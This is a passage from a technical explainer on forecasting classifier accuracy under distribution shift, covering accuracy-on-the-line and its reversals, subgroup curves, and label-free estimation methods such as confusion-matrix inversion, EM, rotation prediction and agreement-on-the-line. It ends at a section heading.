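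Scoring the subgroups separately helps because the two test sets in the first row together contain about 400 conflicting cases. At μ = 0.1, 90% of cases conflict, so accuracy on those 400 determines most of the forecast. Fitting a line through the two overall accuracies estimates the same quantity indirectly. About 70 conflicting cases, plus a good estimate of accuracy on matching ones, would give the same precision as fitting that line to 2,000 cases. So fitting a line to overall accuracy is mainly useful when nobody recorded the cue for each case, or when the shift has no subgroups to count.

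The multiplied noise also exaggerates the differences between seeds. If a tester extended a separate line for each seed from μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.7, noise with a standard deviation of 5.5 points would raise the apparent standard deviation across seeds at μ = 0.1 from 8.9 points to about 10.4.

### Checking the line

Wide spacing between the tested values reduces the multiplication of error, as the table shows, and makes any bend easier to see. For three equally spaced values, the simplest measure of curvature is the second difference,

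$$D = y(0.9) - 2\,y(0.7) + y(0.5)$$

which is zero on a straight line apart from noise. For seed B with 1,000 cases at each value, D has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the test would often miss a real bend of that size. But if the true curve were a parabola with a D of −2.9 points, accuracy at μ = 0.1 would be 12 points below the forecast from the best-fitting line. A curvature test that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if it could have detected a bend large enough to matter at the forecast value.

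Testing for curvature across several seeds reduces the noise, but the tester should also look at each seed separately, because runs that bend in opposite directions can average to a straight line. In a mixture family, a clear bend means something other than the proportions has changed, or that the metric isn't an average over individual cases.

R² is a poor substitute for these checks. Suppose accuracy follows 0.95 − 0.01θ², giving 0.94, 0.91 and 0.86 at θ = 1, 2 and 3. A straight line fits these values with an R² of 0.98, but its forecast at θ = 6 is 0.74, while the true accuracy is 0.59. R² measures how much of the variation among the tested points the line accounts for. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a high R² reveals little about accuracy further out. Krishnamachari recommends plotting the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the line,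 because a U-shape suggests a missing curved term. Here the residuals are −0.003, 0.007 and −0.003, an upside-down U that test noise could easily hide.

R² can also be low when each seed's accuracy is exactly linear, as it is for seeds A, B and C. The pooled regression through their nine accuracies has an R² of only 0.89, and the remaining variation is between seeds.

The tester can check the line more directly by leaving out the most extreme test, fitting the line to the others and forecasting the missing result. For seed B, tests at μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5 give a forecast for μ = 0.1 with a standard error of 2.9 points, and 1,000 cases at μ = 0.1 give a measurement with a standard error of 1.6 points. The difference between the forecast and the measurement has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a miss of up to about 6 points is compatible with a straight line. To check forecasts for new runs,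 the tester has to leave out whole seeds, because leaving out random points would keep other results from the same seeds in the fit and make the forecasts look too accurate.

A successful forecast at the most extreme tested value supports the line only up to that value. It is much weaker evidence if the tester built every test set by resampling one pool of cases, because that guarantees a straight line. Krishnamachari recommends validating a method on data from a deliberately different regime. For a sweep, that could be conflicting cases from another hospital, where accuracy within the subgroups may differ.

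## When does the relation across classifiers curve, vanish or reverse?

Classifiers with higher ID accuracy are also more accurate under a shift only if whatever raised their ID accuracy still helps after the shift. If it no longer has any effect, the relation vanishes, and if it lowers accuracy, the relation reverses. The relation curves if improvements in ID accuracy help under the shift over part of the ID accuracy range but have little effect or do harm over the rest.

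### Exceptions in the original experiments

Miller and colleagues also reported several exceptions to accuracy on the line. The clearest was Camelyon17, in which a classifier detects tumour tissue in small images from breast cancer patients. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and prepares its slides differently. Classifiers with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. The spread remained large when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, narrowed the spread considerably but did not remove it.

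Some of the spread may arise because images from the same slide or hospital look alike. A classifier tends to get similar images right or wrong together, so its accuracy varies by chance more than the size of the test set would suggest. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy varied much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

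Several of the 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 were also exceptions, most notably Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Such noise can reduce one classifier's accuracy much more than another's, even if both have the same ID accuracy. Suppose classifier A uses a feature with class means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1, while B uses a feature with means of 0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have an ID accuracy of 0.977. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is half as large as the natural variation in A's feature but five times as large as that in B's, so A's accuracy falls to 0.963 and B's to 0.652. If the noise in each feature were half as large as that feature's natural variation, both would score 0.963.

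A feature on such a small scale needs a large weight to have much influence. A ridge penalty discourages large weights, and Miller and colleagues found that it improves robustness in this setting. They could not explain why every corruption gave a straighter relation for ImageNet classifiers than for CIFAR-10 classifiers. A good fit for one corruption on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the same corruption will give a good fit on another dataset.

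### How a reversal arises

In a mixture family, simple arithmetic shows when the relation reverses. Let a share μ of the ID cases, and a smaller share μ′ of the OOD cases, have a cue that matches the label. Compare two classifiers, the second of which relies more on the cue. It is g points more accurate on matching cases and h points less accurate on conflicting ones. Moving from the first classifier to the second changes the two accuracies by

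$$\Delta A_{\text{ID}} = \mu g - (1-\mu)h, \qquad \Delta A_{\text{OOD}} = \mu' g - (1-\mu')h$$

ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls if

$$\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} < \frac{h}{g} < \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

With μ = 0.9 and μ′ = 0.5, the second classifier has higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy when it loses between 1 and 9 points on conflicting cases for each point it gains on matching ones. If it gains 1 point and loses 3, its ID accuracy is 0.6 points higher and its OOD accuracy 1 point lower. If it loses only half a point, it is better on both distributions. A milder shift to μ′ = 0.8 raises the lower limit from 1 to 4, so fewer pairs of classifiers switch rank.

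*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same trade-off for linear regression. It shows that adding a spurious feature to a model can lower its ID error and raise its OOD error if the feature's relation to the target changes enough. For example, let the target be y = x + e, where x is a reliable feature and both x and e have variance 1. The spurious feature is s = y + αn, where n is noise with variance 1, and α = 1 in training.

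A model that uses only x has a squared error of 1 on both distributions. The best ID model that uses both features predicts ½x + ½s, which halves the ID error to 0.5. Its error at other values of α is 0.25 + 0.25α². At α = 1.5 the error is 0.81, so the spurious feature still helps. The feature does harm only when α is above about 1.73, and at α = 3 the error is 2.5.

### Reversals on real datasets

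Teney and colleagues looked for reversals on Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the stopping points with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The ID accuracies covered such a narrow range that some of these trends were visible only on enlarged plots.

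To cover a wider range, they trained another 24,000 last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty when layers in the same group relied on the same features. In the clearest cases, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. Engineers would not ordinarily train classifiers this way, so these results are better evidence of what the network's features allow than of what normal training produces.

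Experiments on five other datasets used only well-known training methods, and four of the five showed a reversal to some extent. Teney and colleagues recorded ID and OOD accuracy after every pass through the data on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, and on a task of classifying research papers from different years. The point in training with the best ID accuracy was often not the point with the best OOD accuracy. The same trade-off appeared between training methods. Stopping training at the highest ID accuracy would therefore tend to produce a less robust classifier.

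They also found reversals in other researchers' published results. In one study, language models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy on three tests of whether one sentence implies another, a task whose training data is known to contain shortcuts. The same study found a positive relation for question answering, where the shifts were milder. This fits their informal suggestion that small shifts usually give a rising line and larger ones may break or reverse it. Under an extreme shift, no classifier does well and the line is flat.

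### How selecting by ID accuracy hides a reversal

An earlier large study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had found rising lines, vertical lines, flat lines and shapeless clouds, but never a falling line. Teney and colleagues showed how the choice of classifiers could hide falling lines. They took their 1,000 Camelyon17 classifiers, kept only those trained for ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line. Fixing the length of training had removed the variation that produced the trends, and large differences between the networks hid what remained.

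Many benchmark studies make a similar selection when they tune every method for the highest ID accuracy before comparing OOD results. This discards any classifier that became more robust while losing some ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise *Spawrious*, an image benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, for this. The *Spawrious* paper reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but all the methods it tested had ID accuracies of 98–99%.

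Such a narrow range of ID accuracies can hide a rising line as easily as a falling one. Suppose transformed OOD accuracy rises one for one with transformed ID accuracy, apart from scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1. R² is 0.96 if the transformed ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.20 if selection reduces that standard deviation to 0.05, although the underlying relation is the same. To look for a reversal, the tester has to include classifiers whose training was stopped early or whose ID accuracy is otherwise lower, and plot each network's training history separately.

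### Label noise and irrelevant features

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to fit every training label in Colored MNIST. They varied the share of wrong labels, then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when more were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

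They repeated the experiment with satellite images, each showing one of 30 kinds of object. The training data contained an artificial correlation between region and label, and the noisy version also had label noise with probability 0.5. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks with different designs, widths and training settings.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
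|---|---|---|
| Without added noise | yes | positive |
| With added noise | yes | negative |
| With added noise | no | positive, but weaker than without noise |

The networks in the last row had stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. Noisy labels therefore did not reverse the relation unless the networks memorised them. Further experiments indicated that the spurious correlation was also necessary.

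To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some detail that distinguishes that image from correctly labelled ones. These details are nuisance features, unrelated to the task. Relying on them may barely lower ID accuracy, but a shift can change them. Collecting more data does not necessarily help, because it also adds wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with linear classifiers, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy if the labels were noisy.

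Sanyal and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier after a shift that changes only nuisance features. The classifier labels a case positive if its score, a weighted sum of the features, is above zero. The bound has three conditions:

- The classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in absolute size.
- On average the shift moves these features against their weights, by a weighted average of at least γ.
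- No positive score before the shift is above C, where C is at most τγk.

If the random part of each feature's shift is independent, with spread σ, the chance that a case with a positive score ends up with a negative one is at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

For example, with 100 nuisance features, weights of 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 2 and σ = 1, the shift lowers the score by 5 on average, so even a case that scored 2 will probably end up near −3. The bound guarantees an error rate of at least 98.9% on these cases. With 50 nuisance features, the average drop is only 2.5 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 22%.

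The second condition is hard to meet. If each of the 100 features moved by 0.5 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.5 instead of 5. A slight alignment is enough only if scores are close to zero or there are very many nuisance features, although Sanyal and colleagues argue that even a slight alignment is enough and that a shift is unlikely to be exactly neutral. A spurious correlation that weakens or reverses can produce a strong alignment, because features that used to raise the score for the right class stop doing so or start to lower it. That may be why the image experiments needed both a spurious correlation and label noise.

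The theorem also covers only cases on one side of the decision boundary. A shift that lowers every score moves positive cases across the boundary but keeps negative ones on the same side, so overall accuracy may fall less than one might expect from the bound.

### Curves between majority and minority groups

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, found curved relations when the shift changed only the proportions of two subgroups. In a typical experiment, the training data had 90% majority cases and 10% minority cases, while the OOD test set had equal numbers of each. On each of six datasets, they trained 500 classifiers that differed in architecture, training length and settings. When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the points formed a crescent, which they call a moon shape.

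The relation curved strongly in the three datasets with a spurious correlation and slightly in the three that had a rare subgroup but no such correlation. In one of the first three, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority consisted of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The datasets also differ in other ways, so a controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues is better evidence. They varied the strength of the correlation in the training data and found that a stronger correlation produced a more curved relation.

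The invented classifiers in this table show how a curve between subgroups affects a forecast.

| Classifier | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy (90% majority) | OOD accuracy (50% majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

B is 10 points more accurate than A on the majority group and 10 points less accurate on the minority group, so its ID accuracy is 8 points higher and its OOD accuracy is the same. C is more accurate than B on both groups. A line through A and B gives an OOD accuracy of 0.60 for C, which is 10 points too low. The probit transform does not remove this bend.

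The curve appears only across classifiers, since each classifier's own accuracy is still exactly linear in the share of minority cases. A tester who knows a new classifier's ID accuracy but not its accuracy on each subgroup has to rely on the curve.

The points could mathematically lie off the curve. Liang and colleagues imagine a system that chooses between two classifiers by tossing a coin for each case. A fair coin between A and C would give 0.80 on the majority and 0.50 on the minority, which is better than B. Varying the coin's bias would give the other points on the straight line between A and C, but the classifiers they trained lay well away from such lines. The curve persisted when they compared only classifiers with the same length of training, and it appeared both with and without pretraining.

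In some regions of these plots, every improvement on the majority came with a loss on the minority. Whether overall OOD accuracy also falls there depends on how large the loss is compared with the gain, as in the inequality above.

### Reversed groups within a rising line

A test set can show a clear rising line even if the relation is reversed for most of its cases. Overall OOD accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the parts of the test set, weighted by their shares w_k. Its covariance with ID accuracy across classifiers is therefore

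$$\mathrm{cov}(A_{\text{ID}}, A_{\text{OOD}}) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{cov}(A_{\text{ID}}, A_k)$$

where A_k is accuracy on part k. If 77% of cases have a negative covariance, the other 23% can still make the total positive, but their covariance has to be more than 3.3 times as large.

Salaudeen and colleagues found about this proportion in chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 classifiers on data from four collections to distinguish images with and without a medical finding, and tested them on a fifth collection. ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for the subset of OOD images with the most negative correlation, and found one with 55,000 images and a correlation of −0.60. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

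| OOD test set | Cases | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments, rated for toxicity | 52,823 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from several collections | 2,656 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wild animals | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 6% |

A search like this could pick up chance patterns, so the experimenters chose the cases using one group of classifiers and measured the correlation on another. The reversal also appeared, though more weakly, when the two groups had different kinds of architecture. In random subsets, the correlation stayed positive.

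However, the experimenters did not hold out separate cases to check the result, and the search requires the correct labels, so the result does not show that a hospital could recognise in advance the patients for whom the relation reverses. One category of pleural condition was only slightly more common in the chest X-ray subset than in the full set (68% compared with 61%).

Wrong test labels could also produce a reversed subset, because a better classifier is more likely to give the true answer, which the test then counts as an error. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that the correlation was near zero on the cases that classifiers most often got wrong. This does not fully rule out mislabelling, because when nearly every classifier gets a case wrong, their results vary too little to show much correlation. Mislabelling could perhaps explain a subset as small as the one in PACS, but random labelling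 errors could hardly affect three-quarters of the chest X-rays.

By contrast, the correlations for vision-language models that had not trained on the ID data were all positive on the selected subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00. This fits the idea that models learn the misleading cues from training on the ID data, but the public test images may also have been in these models' pretraining data. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the overall positive correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling, but weakened this to "can be" in the conference version.

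### Are reversals rare, or do benchmarks leave them out?

Reversals may well be rare. Miller and colleagues found rising lines across thousands of models and many kinds of shift. The reversal on satellite images required an added correlation, heavy label noise and networks that memorised the noisy labels. On Camelyon17, ordinary training produced only slight declines, and the reversal on chest X-rays came from a deliberate search.

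Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the usual benchmarks could hardly have revealed many reversals. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the shift must reverse the spurious correlations or make them much less informative. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined still showed accuracy on the line, so they call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that a model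 can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on a misspecified benchmark's OOD data.

Other descriptions of the benchmarks support this. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite images in the *WILDS* test set were taken several years after the training images, a shift that does not reverse the correlations in the training data. According to *Domain Generalization* (2025), standard vision benchmarks such as PACS and VLCS change the appearance of the images but not the relation between image and label. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses the term diversity shift for new kinds of input and correlation shift for a change in spurious correlations. Research that relies mainly on benchmarks with diversity shifts provides little evidence of how often correlation shifts reverse the relation across classifiers.

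This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone chose the benchmarks to avoid reversals. *WILDS* looked for shifts that caused a large drop in accuracy but were still possible to overcome. Every classifier can lose accuracy while their order stays the same, so a large drop is compatible with a rising line. Requiring that the shifts be possible to overcome may have excluded some of the most severe ones, but *WILDS* still includes Camelyon17.

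Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That makes sense for comparing methods meant to resist spurious correlations, but datasets chosen this way cannot show how common reversals are. Some researchers hold that a correlation that persists across most real settings is not spurious. Using it may then be right on average, but can still harm the groups for whom the correlation fails.

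Whether deployment will change a cue that the classifiers use matters more to a forecaster than how often reversals occur in benchmarks. For example, classifiers can detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. If a new hospital's patients also have drains when they are X-rayed, classifiers that use the drain may well stay on a rising line. But if the hospital wants to diagnose patients before treatment, the classifiers that rely most on drains could have the highest ID accuracy and the lowest accuracy in deployment. The forecaster would then need labelled images of untreated patients and a separate plot for them.

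## How can one tell where deployment lies on the sweep without labels?

A line fitted to a sweep gives a forecast only if the tester knows the deployment value of the shift parameter. In a mixture family, that value is a set of proportions, which the tester can estimate from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled deployment data. For other shifts, researchers have replaced the shift parameter with a quantity they can measure without labels, such as how often two classifiers agree. Each method needs an assumption about the shift that the tester can't fully check with unlabelled data.

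### Class proportions from a confusion matrix

The pneumonia classifier in the earlier examples flags 80% of patients with the disease and 4% of those without it. Suppose it flags 11.6% of a hospital's X-rays one winter. If π is the share of patients with pneumonia, then

$$0.116 = 0.80\,\pi + 0.04\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{0.116-0.04}{0.80-0.04} = 0.10$$

The classifier's accuracy line gives 0.944 at π = 0.10, so the hospital has a forecast without labelling a single winter X-ray.

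Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of classes with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each output for each true class. The tester measures the matrix C on labelled held-out data. If q lists the share of each output in deployment and p lists the true class shares, then q = Cp and p = C⁻¹q. For the pneumonia classifier,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.116\\0.884\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.04\\0.20&0.96\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\pi\\1-\pi\end{pmatrix}$$

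The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, because the matrix records its errors. But the training data must include every class that occurs in deployment, and the matrix must be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier flags actual positives at a different rate than actual negatives.

The share of patients a classifier flags is, by itself, a poor estimate of the share who are sick. In Lipton and colleagues' example, the classifier flags 5% of patients in January. If it catches half of the sick and flags 0.05% of the healthy, then 9.9% of patients are sick, about twice the share flagged.

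With 1,000 winter X-rays, the 11.6% has a standard error of 1.0 point. Dividing by 0.76 gives a standard error of 1.3 points for π, but the accuracy line is so flat that an error of that size changes the forecast by only 0.2 points. For a classifier that flagged 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.10, and the estimate of π would be nearly useless without a very large sample.

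### Joint proportions by expectation-maximisation

To find the correlation strength μ, the tester needs to know how often each label occurs together with each value of the cue. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, treat every combination of label and cue as a class of its own. They train a model to estimate the probability of each combination from the input, which requires training data that record the cue. They then estimate the deployment shares by expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between two steps:

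$$r_m(x)=\frac{\pi_m\,p(m\mid x)/p_m}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p(k\mid x)/p_k}, \qquad \pi_m \leftarrow \text{average of } r_m(x)$$

Here p(m|x) is the model's output for group m, p_m is the group's share in training, and π_m is the current estimate of its share in deployment. The left-hand step recalculates each case's group probabilities as if the current estimate were right. The right-hand step averages those probabilities over all unlabelled cases to get a new estimate.

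A simplified example has fixed class proportions and only two groups, matching and conflicting cases. In training, 90% of cases match. Suppose the model's output for "matching" is always either 0.98 or 0.50, and 53.7% of deployment cases get the higher output. The outputs average 0.76, which is too high because each one still reflects the training share of 90%. Repeating the two steps gives 0.63, 0.56 and 0.53, and eventually settles at 0.50. The forecast accuracy for the classifier with the accuracy line 0.55 + 0.40μ is then 0.75.

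Sun and colleagues used the estimated proportions to correct a classifier's outputs, not to forecast its accuracy, so their experiments test the estimates only indirectly. They built sweeps of 21 mixtures from Colored MNIST and from CheXpert chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was sex. They ran EM on unlabelled batches of 64 or 512 cases. With the larger batches, the corrected classifier's AUROC came closer to its value with the true proportions.

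EM also needs calibrated outputs, because it treats them as true probabilities. Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2023) report in the supplement to the conference version of *Beyond Invariance* that omitting calibration on CheXpert opened a large gap between corrections based on EM and those based on the true proportions. The confusion-matrix method does not need calibration, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that uses only the predicted labels. But the *Beyond Invariance* supplement cites evidence that EM is much better when the classifier is calibrated.

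Recording the cue for every training case can be expensive. Sun and colleagues removed up to 94% of the cue labels and replaced them with a model's predictions. The corrected classifier's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on three benchmark datasets but fell from 85.0% to 80.4% on a fourth, a set of online comments.

### What both estimates assume

The confusion matrix gives the right class proportions only if inputs within each class are distributed as they were in the test data. EM requires the same within each combination of label and cue. The forecast line already requires this stable-subgroup assumption, so a tester who trusts the line needs no further assumption about the shift. But if it fails, both the estimated position and the line are wrong.

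Suppose a classifier detects 90% of collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 50% of those without one, and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. In the test data, 80% of sick patients had drains, so the measured detection rate is 82%. In deployment, 20% of patients are sick and none has a drain. The classifier flags 14% of patients, and the calculation gives a prevalence of 11.7% instead of 20%. The forecast accuracy is 93.5%, while the true accuracy is 86%. Even with the right prevalence, the line would have given 92.4%.

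### Rotation prediction

For shifts that change the inputs themselves, there may be no proportion to estimate. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, instead measure how well the same network performs a second task that needs no human labelling. They trained networks to recognise the object in an image and also to identify the image's rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The tester rotates the unlabelled images and so knows the correct rotation of each one.

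They then froze each network and measured both accuracies on many synthetic test sets. For handwritten digits, they made 1,000 test sets by pasting the digits onto different photographs. For CIFAR-10 and for 12 classes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they made 500 test sets each by adding corruptions or combining random changes such as sharpening and rotation. Every image kept its original label.

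Classification accuracy rose almost linearly with rotation accuracy across the test sets, with a correlation of 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on COCO. For five networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation averaged 0.983 with a standard deviation of 0.005. It was somewhat lower with 100 classes, between 0.91 and 0.95. Deng and colleagues suggest that both tasks use the same internal features, so a shift that degrades those features lowers accuracy on both.

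They fitted a line to the synthetic test sets and used it to forecast accuracy on real ones.

| Training data | Real test set | Forecast (%) | True accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | SVHN, house numbers | 24.8 | 23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | USPS, digits from mail | 53.1 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| COCO | Caltech | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| COCO | Pascal | 89.3 | 86.4 |
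| COCO | ImageNet | 91.0 | 87.8 |

The root mean square error was 8.9 points for the digits and 2.7 for the COCO network. On CIFAR-10.1, the forecast was off by 3.7 points and predicted less than half of the network's drop from 94.8% on the original test set. Counting the predictions with low uncertainty sometimes worked better, with an error of 0.4 points for the COCO network. But the best cut-off for "low" differed between datasets, and a tester without labels could not have known which to use.

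The line also depends on the kinds of shift in the synthetic test sets, all of which changed how the images looked. If deployment reversed the correlation between objects and their backgrounds, a network might detect rotations as accurately as before but misclassify far more objects. The method also fails for objects such as balls, which look much the same at any angle.

### Agreement between classifiers

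Baek and colleagues replaced the labels with a second classifier and measured agreement, the share of cases on which the two classifiers give the same output. They plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for many pairs of neural networks, with the probit transform on both axes. When the networks' OOD and ID accuracies lay close to a line, the pairs' agreements also lay close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line.

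The simplest way to forecast deployment accuracy is to measure agreement between pairs of networks on ID data and on unlabelled deployment data, fit a line to the transformed values, and apply that line to each network's ID accuracy. This requires no value of θ, because the unlabelled data come from deployment itself.

A more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. If a is the fitted slope, then for networks h and h′

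$$\frac{z_{\text{OOD}}(h)+z_{\text{OOD}}(h')}{2} = g_{\text{OOD}} + a\left(\frac{z_{\text{ID}}(h)+z_{\text{ID}}(h')}{2}-g_{\text{ID}}\right)$$

where z is a transformed accuracy and g is the pair's transformed agreement. Only the two OOD accuracies on the left are unknown. Two networks give one equation with two unknowns, but three networks give three equations with three unknowns, so the method needs at least three. The table gives the fitted lines and ALine-D's average error in percentage points.

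| OOD test data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² of accuracy, agreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 | 1.5 |
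| FMoW satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 | 5.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 | 5.0 |

The accuracy and agreement lines can differ even when both fit closely. On CIFAR-10.2, both have an R² above 0.99, but for a network with an ID accuracy of 0.95, the accuracy line gives 0.836 and the agreement line gives 0.876. CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of six well-fitting shifts on which the slopes differed significantly.

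A tester could have used the low R² for agreement on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, which requires no labels, as a reason not to trust a linear fit there. Nobody has proved that weak linear relations for agreement and for accuracy must occur together, so this check relies on the pattern across the datasets tested.

Someone with only one classifier can use copies saved during its training. With these, the average estimation error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The classifiers should be neural networks, because although random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers can share the networks' accuracy line, their agreement followed different lines on foggy CIFAR-10 images.

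Classifiers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Two classifiers that use only the same misleading cue give the same output on every case, so their agreement does not change when their accuracy falls from 0.9 at μ = 0.9 to 0.1 at μ = 0.1.

### The source of randomness

Models fine-tuned briefly from one pretrained network are especially likely to share mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making such models differ: random initial weights for the final layer, a different order of the training data, and a different random 10% of the data. The experiments cover final layers trained on top of a frozen CLIP network, and the language models GPT-2 and OPT, fully fine-tuned at a low learning rate.

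Only random initialisation of the final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With different data orders or subsets, the models agreed almost as often on shifted data as on ID data, so the fitted line was close to the diagonal, which would imply that accuracy barely falls. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score.

| What differed between models | CIFAR-10 corruptions | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI, sentence pairs |
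|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The choice matters less when training moves the weights further, and any of the three sources works for networks trained from scratch over many passes. But a tester who makes "different seeds" of a fine-tuned model only by shuffling the data could confidently forecast almost no drop.

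Combining language models with different pretraining also worked. Llama, GPT and OPT models fine-tuned on the same task lay on one accuracy line and a matching agreement line. But agreement did not reliably predict the accuracy of pretrained models used without fine-tuning. It was also not always the best method, even where its line fitted well. On ImageNetV2, ALine-D had an error of 8.4%, compared with 3.0% for a method based on each model's confidence.

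### Adapting the classifier to deployment data

Agreement is least useful where the points do not lie on a line, but test-time adaptation can bring them closer to one. Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on unlabelled deployment data, for instance by recalculating the averages that its normalisation layers use, or by adjusting those layers to make its outputs more certain. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such methods on more than 30 kinds of network.

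On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, R² rose from 0.39 to 1.00 for accuracy and from 0.18 to 1.00 for agreement after adaptation with a method called TENT. The average error of the accuracy forecasts fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. On Camelyon17, R² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

A possible reason comes from the Gaussian model of accuracy on the line, in which a shift that only rescales the class means and the spread of the data gives an exact line. Kim and colleagues compared the networks' internal features for clean and noisy images. Before adaptation, the class means had a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the covariances had a similarity of 0.75. TENT raised these to 0.99 and 0.97, so the remaining shift was mostly a change of scale. The Gaussian model's predicted slope for that change was 0.75, close to the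 fitted 0.78. This supports the explanation for accuracy, but the model's theorem does not cover agreement.

Adaptation changes the classifier's weights, so the forecast applies to the adapted network. An earlier sweep of the original network is little help in predicting how the adapted one will perform. A company that deploys a fixed classifier cannot use the tighter line to forecast that classifier's accuracy.

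### The suitability filter

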